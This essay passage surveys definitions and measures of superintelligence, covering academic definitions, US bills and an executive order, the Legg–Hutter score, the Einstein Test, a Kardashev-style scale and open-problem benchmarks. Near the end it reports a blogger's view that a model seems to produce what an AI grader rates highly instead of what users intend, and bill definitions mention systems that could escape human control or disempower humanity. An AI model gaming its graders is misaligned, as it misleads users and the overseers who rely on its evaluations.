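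One ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it is unclear whether a fair comparison would be with one person or with many. Genewein and colleagues avoid the question by comparing the system with the best that a large group could achieve, whether through teamwork or through its most gifted member. At a minimum, an ASI would reliably outperform a hypothetical group with these advantages:

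- It has tens of thousands of members, about as many as a whole specialized research field or a large corporation.
- All of them work at expert level and coordinate well.
- They spend ten years on a single problem or task.
- They have the technology, textbooks and other products of culture that were available in 2010.

The ASI would also finish sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time or less. If the group had 20,000 members, the system would have to do better in one year than they could in ten, which is 200,000 person-years of expert labour.

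This leaves a wide gap between AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a system performing at expert level, but no higher, across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. They don't name the levels in between.

### Why human ability is a moving target

The definition specifies the year 2010 because people's abilities depend on their tools. A mathematician with a computer, modern textbooks and a century of new theorems can solve problems that an equally gifted one in 1926 could not. If "human performance" includes whatever tools people have at the time, it rises with each advance in technology, including AI.

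Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which people could in principle match an ASI on any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. If this counted as human performance, no system could ever be superintelligent. Fixing the technology at 2010 rules this out, because the group could not build an ASI with what was available then.

The drawback is that nobody can measure this baseline. No evaluator can hire tens of thousands of experts for a decade or make them forget what they have learned since 2010. The nearest substitute is to test a system on a problem that a research field has already failed to solve. But the experts in a field seldom work as one coordinated group, and success on a single problem proves little, because an ASI has to outperform the experts on virtually all problems.

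Genewein and colleagues consider a different definition, which they call "human obsolescence" and which needs no fixed date. A system would be superintelligent if it performed virtually the same alone as it did with a large group of people. In chess, for example, a person and a program playing together could for some years beat a program playing alone. Today's best programs gain little or nothing from a human partner, so they would meet a version of the definition limited to chess.

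They reject it for two reasons. It may be much harder to meet than the first definition, because people might still add something useful long after a system had met that one, especially if AI also made people more capable. The name could also lead readers to think, wrongly, that people would have no role left. Even if people could add no thinking to a system's work, somebody would still have to direct that work towards results people find worthwhile. Chess programs no longer need human advice, for example, but people still decide which games they want to play and watch.

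### Four hard cases

Four invented systems bring out the differences between the definitions:

- **The fast mind** has ordinary human abilities but runs a thousand times faster than a brain.
- **The million workers** are copies of one competent office worker, who can send one another messages.
- **The savant** has extreme abilities and serious deficits compared with people.
- **The clock-blind system** is far better than any person or organization at everything except telling the time from a clock with hands.

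| Definition | Fast mind | Million workers | Savant | Clock-blind system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Only if speed alone counts | No | No | No |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Yes, as the speed form | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Chalmers's AI++ | No | No | Depends how its abilities are combined | Yes, if its lead is large enough |
| Top level of the Morris scheme | Only if most tasks are timed | Probably not | No | Yes |
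| Aguirre's superintelligence | No | Probably not | No | Probably |
| Genewein and colleagues' ASI | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Human obsolescence | No | No | No | Yes, if the clock matters little |

The fast mind gets about 19 years of thinking time each week. In a one-hour exam it would have nearly six weeks, so it would beat almost anyone at a task with a tight deadline. Without a deadline, it would do no better than an ordinary person willing to spend as long on the task. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge questioned in 1993 whether speed alone is enough, asking whether a thousand years of a dog's life would "add up to any human insight". A person would gain more from the extra time than a dog, because people can study, take notes and build on earlier work. But the fast mind would still produce only a thousand years of work in a calendar year, compared with 200,000 in the example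 of 20,000 experts.

The million workers, by contrast, supply a million years of labour in a year, five times the amount in that example, but it isn't expert labour. Extra workers help with checking documents or searching for a useful chemical, but much less with problems that depend on rare talent. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves, although the team had strong advisers and gave him a hard game. Copies of one worker would also share the same gaps in knowledge. Walmart employs about two million people, who differ from one another, and nobody calls it superintelligent. Bostrom illustrates collective superintelligence with a far larger group, a planet with a million times Earth's population.

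Nearly every definition requires breadth and so excludes the savant. Chalmers's is the exception because it refers only to how intelligent the system is overall, so whether the savant qualifies depends on how much its strengths count against its deficits.

A system that couldn't read clocks would fail Good's definition even if it could outdo every university and company in the world, which seems perverse. The human obsolescence definition is more sensible. Under it, the flaw matters only as much as a person who could read clocks would improve the system's results, and that improvement would be small.

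### Dominance and the word "virtually"

One advantage of Good's "all" is that it avoids the dispute over how to weight different abilities. If one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it dominates the other, and it comes out ahead under any weights. Suppose that $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scores of systems A and B on task $i$, and that $w_i$ is the positive weight someone gives the task. A's lead in the weighted total is

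$$\sum_i w_i a_i-\sum_i w_i b_i=\sum_i w_i\,(a_i-b_i)$$

If A dominates B, none of the brackets is negative and at least one is positive, so the total is positive whatever the weights. Splitting a task in two can't reverse the order. Regrading the tasks on a different ordinal scale can't either, because dominance depends only on who did better at each task. So a machine that surpassed every person at every task would be ahead of us even if, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, intelligence has no single measure.

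But dominance shows only that one system is ahead, not how far. Good's "far surpass" and Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" both require some way to measure the lead. Dominance is also extremely demanding, because a system that dominates every person must at least equal the best person in the world at every task. Humans don't even dominate mice, which are much better at following a scent. If only dominance counted, no one could call a human more intelligent than a mouse.

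Bostrom and Genewein and colleagues avoid this with the word "virtually", but allowing exceptions means deciding which ones are acceptable. Suppose that a test has 100 tasks. A very able person scores 90 on each, while the clock-blind system scores 100 on 99 of them and zero on the clock. Their weighted totals are equal when the clock has a weight $w$ such that

$$100\,(1-w)=90$$

This gives a weight of 10%. With equal weights, clock reading counts for only 1%, and the system wins easily. To put the person ahead, a tester would have to split clock reading into at least 12 separate tasks while leaving the others whole. The weights are necessary here, but almost any reasonable set gives the same answer.

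Other exceptions are more serious. If the system could not remember anything from one day to the next, giving that failure a 1% weight would be absurd. As with the Levels of AGI, the result also depends on how finely someone divides the tasks, so "virtually all" has no definite value as a percentage until someone settles the list.

### A call for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it could proceed safely and controllably. Hundreds of public figures signed, including AI researchers, Nobel laureates and national security officials. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive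 tasks.

"All humans" could mean each person separately, as in the Morris scheme, or everyone working together, which is closer to Aguirre's definition. A system that could beat any individual chemist but not the world's chemists combined would be superintelligent only in the first sense. "Essentially all", like "virtually all", leaves open what exceptions are allowed.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, warn that a shared term can create an "illusion of consensus". They focus on AGI but note that similar disagreements affect "superintelligence". One person may have signed a public appeal about superintelligence because of the risk of human extinction and another because of unemployment, and the two could disagree about whether a particular system should be legal. This disagreement does little harm there because an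 appeal isn't binding. A short phrase that many people can support may even be more useful in an appeal than a precise one that divides them.

### Definitions in bills

Two bills in the United States Congress define artificial superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shortly before the October statement. An AI counts as superintelligent under their definition if it has, or people can easily modify it to have, all three of these characteristics:

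1. It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can potentially change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

The second condition resembles Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI, since "match" doesn't require outperforming anyone. The other two conditions concern independence and control. A system that answered scientific questions better than any laboratory, but did nothing else, would not be superintelligent under this bill.

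Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 by proposing a permanent ban. According to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any system that can match or exceed human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people can easily modify to do so. It would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The wording reported when they unveiled the bill on 23 September was narrower. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, a system must now exceed human performance across most domains, though there is still a separate test for systems that could destroy or disempower humanity.

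The next table applies the political and legal definitions to the same four systems, including the meaning President Trump gave to "Super Intelligence" in a September 2026 order.

| Definition | Fast mind | Million workers | Savant | Clock-blind system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Only if speed alone counts | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | If it might escape control | If they might escape control | Probably not | If it might escape control |
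| Sanders and Casar's summary | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's wording of 23 September | If speed counts, or it could disempower humanity | If volume counts, or they could disempower humanity | Only if it could disempower humanity | Yes |
| Trump's order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sanders and Casar's summary would require only one copy working at normal speed, not a million workers, because a competent office worker matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. The test for disempowerment is quite different from the academic definitions because it depends on how much damage a system could do. It could cover a system that was useless at conversation but brilliant at designing viruses. This is a sensible addition to a law meant to prevent catastrophe, although it would be difficult to prove that a system could overthrow a government unless it were allowed to try.

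### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence". Sanders and Casar announced their ban the next day. The two sides disagreed about policy and also meant different things by the word.

A week later Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official communications. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the definition, which adopts the existing legal meaning of AI: a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue objectives that people set. Spam filters and software that recommends films both fit this description.

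The order has had little direct legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that it changes no statute, places no obligations on private companies and contains no penalties. It does require the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, by late November. The proposal must assess whether the new definition should replace the current legal definition of AI. Only Congress can make that change, but a broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under the laws that rely on the current one.

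Both "AI" and "Super Intelligence" remain in use. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an AI supply chain initiative, calls it a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for large language models at or near the high bar of superintelligence.

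The confusion has practical consequences. The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warns companies that a federal document that doesn't mention artificial intelligence may be using "super intelligence" instead. A contractor who searches government notices for "AI" could miss a relevant one. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* notes that federal wording may also differ from the wording of state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance programmes.

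The new term may spread beyond government. In late November Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reported that a binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and could be challenged on free-speech grounds. If such a rule took effect, a company that used a simple program to sort invoices might have to tell investors that it used super intelligence. Investors would then find it harder to identify companies trying to build the kind of system Bostrom described.

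### What a vague definition costs

A vague definition of superintelligence matters most when people can go to prison for misjudging whether a system meets it. Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and it would create a federal agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill has poor prospects in the current Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

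OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted the coincidence and reported that Brockman had said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If AGI means the median human level on most cognitive tasks, any AGI matches human performance across a broad range of them. If the summary's wording had been law, Brockman's remark could therefore have been used in court as evidence against OpenAI.

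Changing "match" to "exceed" sets a higher standard but doesn't specify which people the system must exceed. Astra might exceed the average adult in most school subjects and still fall short of the best specialist in each. Scores also depend on the test conditions, and Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games include both 99.9% and 17.5%.

A definition that requires superiority at everything would be clearer, but easy to evade. A developer could train a system to fail at one harmless task, such as reading clocks, and keep every dangerous ability. The clause about systems that people can "easily" modify, which appears in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and in Sanders and Casar's summary, prevents this but creates another problem. A developer could break the law with a system that had seemed to fall well below the limit, because somebody else later found a better way to run it. OpenAI found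 a better way to run an earlier model when it changed two settings of the harness and almost tripled the model's score on the same puzzle games.

A ban on development has to apply before anyone finishes the system, but all these definitions depend on what the finished system can do. Genewein and colleagues' definition would be especially unsuitable for a law, because a court could not find out what tens of thousands of experts would have achieved in ten years with 2010 technology. They wrote it to discuss how AI might develop, and a rough standard is good enough for that.

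One solution is to define superintelligence loosely and attach legal duties to something measurable, as the U.S. Senate bill does. Its definition of superintelligence helps describe what a federal testing programme would study, but developers of any system trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations must take part. A developer who refused would pay at least $1 million a day. Companies can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and nobody has to decide what counts as a domain. Aguirre likewise proposes hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI.

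Computing power is only a rough guide to ability, and the relationship changes over time. According to Genewein and colleagues, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three a year, perhaps more. At that rate, a system that needed $1.5\times10^{26}$ operations in 2025 would need $5\times10^{25}$ a year later. That is half the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, so its developer would no longer have to take part. The bill would let the energy secretary propose a new threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

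## Measuring ability above the human level

A scale that compares AI systems with people stops being informative at about the point where superintelligence would begin. Suppose that 1,000 adults take a test of planning and an AI system beats them all. Its percentile is 100 whether it narrowly beats the best person or plans ten times as far ahead. A larger sample only raises the limit to the best person's score in it.

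### Ceilings, graders and contests

Tests can also be too easy to measure a system's full ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored nearly perfectly on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and describes these scores as the most the tests can measure.

Under the S-shaped curve in Ho and colleagues' capability index, large differences in capability can produce almost no difference in scores near the top of a test. A model whose capability is five units above a test's difficulty should get 99.3% of the questions right, and a model ten units above should get 99.995%. On a 50-question test, both would most likely get full marks, even though the gap in capability between them is as large as the gap between the weaker one and a model that scores only 50%.

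Harder questions would separate the two models, but somebody has to write them and mark the answers. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in one batch in October 2026, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. A referee who needed a week for each would take nearly 14 years. Business plans and policy proposals are even harder to grade, because nobody can check them line by line. A grader less able than the system may prefer whichever answer is easiest to follow, or mark down a correct answer because it looks wrong.

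In some fields, AI systems can compete with one another. Chess ratings have no ceiling, since a program that beats the current best gets a higher rating. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, discuss a proposal by Masum and colleagues to rate AI systems in a similar way on many tasks. They object that somebody still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one matters. Contests also need a clear winner, which most useful work doesn't have.

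### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that makes no reference to people. They turned their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
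- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen computer called the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
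- $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the score, the sum of all the weighted rewards.

Three small games show how the sum works. Each lasts four rounds, and in each round the agent presses left or right.

- **Constant** pays 0.25 for every press of left.
- **Alternate** pays 0.25 in the first round, and again whenever the agent presses a different button from the one before.
- **Slide** takes place on a playground slide. Left means resting at the bottom, which pays 0.05. Right means climbing, which pays nothing, but in the next round the agent slides down whatever it presses and earns 0.4.

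One agent, Steady, always presses left, and the other, Switcher, alternates between left and right, starting with left. The program lengths below are invented, and real ones would be longer.

| Game | Shortest program | Weight | Steady's reward | Switcher's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alternate | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Slide | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

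$$\Upsilon(\text{Steady})=\tfrac14(1)+\tfrac1{16}(0.25)+\tfrac1{32}(0.2)\approx0.272$$

$$\Upsilon(\text{Switcher})=\tfrac14(0.5)+\tfrac1{16}(1)+\tfrac1{32}(0.45)\approx0.202$$

Steady wins because it does best in the simplest game, even though Switcher does better in the other two.

Neither of these agents learns, but Legg and Hutter also rank some that do. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue is useless at everything else. A simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since almost every environment has some pattern it can use. But it cannot learn to alternate actions, because it ignores its own previous action. A version that remembers the last two steps can learn this, and one that also plans two rewards ahead learns to climb the slide.

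AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score on the scale by definition. The scale therefore extends above the human level, although nobody knows where people would fall on it. Legg and Hutter wondered whether the human brain, which is specialized for human senses, might do no better than some learning algorithms.

Genewein and colleagues picture the path from AGI to superintelligence as a rise in this score, but they do not use the formula literally. They add that AIXI is a way of learning, so it should be compared with the method that produces a language model, not with a finished model already trained on much of the internet.

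### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose that a different reference machine has a built-in command for "not the same as last time". Alternate might then need only 2 bits and Constant 4, so their weights change places:

$$\Upsilon(\text{Steady})=\tfrac1{16}(1)+\tfrac14(0.25)+\tfrac1{32}(0.2)\approx0.131$$

$$\Upsilon(\text{Switcher})=\tfrac1{16}(0.5)+\tfrac14(1)+\tfrac1{32}(0.45)\approx0.295$$

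Switcher now has more than twice Steady's score, although the agents and the games are exactly the same.

Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machines were simple. One reason was that any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to each environment's complexity.

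Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this protection is much weaker than it sounds. One of their proofs turns the best possible agent into nearly the worst:

1. Take AIXI, designed for one reference machine, and note its first action.
2. Invent an environment in which that action leads to "hell", with no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to "heaven", with the highest reward for ever.
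3. Choose a new reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and leaves the other 0.1% for everything else.
4. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

The new machine need not be very different from the old one. Dividing the weight of all the other environments by a thousand is like adding about ten bits to each of their programs, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Leike and Hutter use a similar trick to make "do nothing" score as almost the most intelligent policy. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

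Ten bits would do far less damage to a system that only makes predictions. When its prediction is wrong, it sees the right answer and can adjust. An agent that wrongly expects an action to be disastrous will avoid it, so it may never discover the mistake.

Leike and Hutter call the contrived machines in these proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One researcher tried to derive a definition from how easily universal machines can imitate each other, and found that the calculation does not converge. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translation to some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this only shifts the problem to choosing the standard machine. A sensible precaution would be to calculate scores on several ordinary machines and trust only the rankings that hold on all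 of them.

Dominance, which ranks systems without using weights, doesn't help here. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. For every agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else, so even a superintelligence would not dominate a program that does nothing. Dominance is useful only over a smaller set of environments, such as the tasks people care about, and choosing that set makes the ranking depend on human interests again.

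### Why nobody can calculate the score

Even with an agreed reference machine, Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. There are also infinitely many environments to test.

A tester could generate random programs, run the agent in the environments they describe, and weight the results by program length. Legg and Hutter also suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that takes running time into account. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They describe the score as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true value, but no one knows how close they are.

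An older test by Hernández-Orallo, the C-Test, applies the same mathematics to letter puzzles. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12, and the next letter is g. Difficulty is based on the pattern's complexity, not on how many people solve the puzzle. Testers could therefore, in principle, generate puzzles too hard for any person and still know the answers. But the C-Test covers only prediction, so a high score would be weak evidence of an agent's ability to act.

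### The objection to simplicity

Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, but the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ gives the same first four numbers and then 58. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that would guess 10.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to define intelligence by the quality of decisions but reject this use of Occam's razor. They object that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They also know of no serious reason to think that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Particles combine into planets, and people into firms and nations, so simple and complex things exist side by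 side. Manski thinks scientists can report what each plausible hypothesis predicts instead of choosing one.

The charge of vagueness is only partly fair, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine. The second charge is harder to answer. Some environments must count for less than others, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total, but this doesn't justify halving the weight with each extra bit of description. Under this rule, an environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of less than one part in a million trillion trillion. Running a hospital would take far more than 100 bits to describe, so being brilliant at it would add practically nothing to a system's score. The score is useful for thinking about intelligence without reference to people, but it is a poor guide to whether a system is superhuman at work that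 matters to them.

### The Einstein Test

Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, propose asking an AI system to repeat one of history's great discoveries without knowing about it. They want insights that introduced new concepts and changed human affairs, such as calculus or relativity. They leave out lucky finds such as penicillin. The test has six steps:

1. The developers describe their system and how they will train it, and a committee checks the plan for bias.
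2. The committee announces which discovery it has chosen.
3. The system receives the data available before that discovery. For special relativity, this means nothing later than Einstein's work of 1905.
4. The developers train the system on these data, and the committee makes sure that nobody nudges it towards the solution.
5. The system gets the questions that puzzled scientists at the time. Historians help to word them so that they don't give away the answer, or even suggest that there is one.
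6. A separate team supplies the results of any experiment the system asks for, provided that people could have carried it out at the time.

The system passes if it produces a theory formally equivalent to relativity, or one that includes it. Physicists already understand relativity, so this avoids the problem of graders who can't judge the answer.

The test assumes that the committee can remove every trace of later knowledge, and that a system able to repeat an old discovery can probably make new ones. Ordinary commercial models can't take it, because their training data covers relativity. Developers would have to train a new system on old material alone, and much less text existed in 1905 than today. Benrimoh and colleagues accept that a system might fail for lack of training text and still become superintelligent. They leave the technical details of each case to the committee and report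 no trials.

Despite its aim, the test also can't measure ability above the human level, because passing would show only that a system had matched Einstein on one problem. The proposal therefore includes a later stage in which successful systems learn from all current data and work on problems that people haven't solved.

### A Kardashev-style scale

In the 1960s, the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by how much energy they could use. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, adapts the idea to AI. The levels run from 0 (fixed automation) through 4 (full AGI) to 5 (superintelligence). The scale has ten axes, including planning, memory, tool use, cooperation and economic output. A weighted geometric mean combines them into an index from 0 to 1, so a zero on any axis with nonzero weight makes the index zero.

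Each axis runs from a baseline, such as a well-tuned language model, to a target, such as a team of experts. Anything above the target counts as 1, so if the target is an expert team, the index can't measure how far a system has surpassed it.

Level 5 has a separate test for this. Evaluators sort the tasks into families and compare the system with a group of experts in each one:

$$m=\frac{q_A-q_H}{s/\sqrt n}$$

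Here $q_A$ and $q_H$ are the average quality of the system's work and the experts' work, $n$ is the number of tasks, and $s$ is how much the difference in quality varies from task to task. The system counts as superhuman in that family if the margin $m$ reaches a set threshold, such as 2. Coverage is the share of families in which the system is superhuman, and level 5 requires at least 95%.

The margin measures how sure the evaluators can be that the system is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Suppose a system averages 0.91 and the experts 0.90, with $s$ at 0.05. On 25 tasks, the margin is 1 and the system fails. On 400 tasks, the same lead gives a margin of 4 and the system passes. Another system with a lead of 0.20, and $s$ also at 0.20, gets a margin of 5 on 25 tasks. The margins of 4 and 5 are similar, but the second system's lead is 20 times as large. Reporting the lead itself, with a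 range of uncertainty, would be more informative.

Coverage is the better idea because it measures breadth directly. With 20 families, a threshold of 95% would allow one failure, so a system that was superhuman at everything except reading clocks could still qualify. However, the formal rule also requires the full margin in every family, which makes coverage 100%. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the lower figure as a reminder.

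The scale also measures how efficiently a system improves itself. The self-improvement coefficient, $\kappa$, is the gain in the index per unit of resources the system spends on its own initiative. If the index rises from 0.50 to 0.56 while the system spends \$30,000, $\kappa$ is 0.002 per \$1,000. Because gains get harder to see near the top of the index, Chojecki converts the index to a stretched scale, on which a rise from 0.90 to 0.931 counts as much as one from 0.50 to 0.60. A system at level 5 must keep improving without slowing down in at least 80% of the families.

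Chojecki proves that a level 3 system, or "baby AGI", will reach level 5 with finite resources under certain conditions. These include a minimum rate of progress on every axis until the system reaches the required level, and a minimum rate of growth in every margin that is still too small, so most of the conclusion is already assumed. Whether real systems meet these conditions is an open question. The paper uses synthetic experiments to illustrate the scale and does not test real systems.

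### Open problems as a test

In mathematics, we can recognize superhuman work without asking a human to grade it. If a proof is written in the language Lean, a computer can check every step. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, anyone can run the check, so nobody has to trust the company that produced the proof. If no person had solved the problem before, the result also needs no human baseline.

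In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that computer scientists had widely believed since 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether on–off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list, where each rule mentions up to three switches. With 100 switches there are more than $10^{30}$ settings. Under the hypothesis, a method could be faster than trying every setting, but the time it needed would still have to grow exponentially with the number of switches.

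UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes the algorithm that OpenAI's model found. The algorithm counts all the solutions and uses a manageable amount of memory. Its running time grows more slowly than any exponential but faster than any fixed power of the number of switches, so the result does not settle whether P equals NP. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers had relied on the hypothesis, although the new method has little practical use so far.

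The two companies' models independently reached almost the same proof on 16 October, and Lean verified both proofs. Two independent successes are better evidence of a real capacity than one, which might have been a fluke.

Lean checks only the statement it is given, so people still have to make sure that statement is the one they care about. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly weaker time limit than the paper does. That limit is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. In the Navier–Stokes case, The Next Web found that the published result was narrower than the announcement had implied.

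Judging how hard a problem was also depends on people. The usual evidence is that experts failed to solve it for years, but they may have been taking the wrong approach. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. The same may apply to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which few people doubted.

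Some problems listed as open have already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems, had called them open because he did not know of any solutions.

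A list of successes also leaves out the failures. A system that solves 10 of 12 problems is very different from one that solves 10 of 10,000. OpenAI's mathematical advisory panel has recommended that companies publish how they select problems, which would help outsiders tell the two apart. The resources used also matter. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, so that result is evidence about a large organized group of agents, not a single one.

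Finally, a correct proof isn't necessarily a good explanation. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the Exponential Time Hypothesis, said in The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* that he would have preferred a human to find the proof and explain the thinking behind it. Lean cannot grade an explanation, although explaining ideas is a large part of a mathematician's job.

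### Superhuman proofs and ordinary work

Solving a famous open problem is weak evidence that a system handles everyday work well. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how Claude Fable 5.2 turned a tiny keyboard into a games console on its first attempt, apparently without any public instructions. Asked to launch a business, the model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales reps about park and water projects before they go out to bid. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The essay calls the model only "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

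Both accounts are based on users' impressions of public models, whereas Enter.co reports that an internal OpenAI model found the refutation. The accounts suggest that one model can have both great strengths and ordinary weaknesses, but they are not evidence about that internal model.

The contrast probably arises because a proof has an exact goal and an automatic check. A system can try thousands of approaches and discard those that fail, losing only computing time. Working out what a user wants has no such check, so a system that misjudges it gains little from trying again. If so, proving more theorems would be weak evidence of better judgement elsewhere, even if each theorem were harder than the last.

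DeepMind's definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform people at virtually all tasks, so a single spectacular success can't establish it. Refuting a hypothesis, for example, is evidence about only one kind of task. As long as people remain better at parts of ordinary work, neither people nor AI systems are better at everything.

Testing systems on ordinary work still requires reliable graders. According to thezvi, Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. Human graders can catch this as long as they can recognize work better than the models produce. Once the models regularly outdo them, human graders will find it much harder to tell a slightly better report from a far better one.

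## Whether human traits are the right yardstick

Some critics think that humans were the wrong standard for AI long before any system outperformed its human graders. They doubt that "human level" has a definite meaning, or that human abilities cover much of the range of possible abilities. They also worry about how the comparison affects research and the way people see themselves.

### Which people?

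Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level intelligence" cannot define AGI because people differ in culture, upbringing, education and the tools they use. Majumdar calls the phrase a sociological comparison. Nobody has settled which tasks count, how to combine the results, or how much time and equipment the people should get.

AI researchers often make the problem worse by comparing models with whichever people are easiest to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid online workers, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). Expert baselines can mislead too. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, specialists in the relevant field average about 70%. A model that scored 60% would fall below this "human level" even though it would beat nearly everyone.

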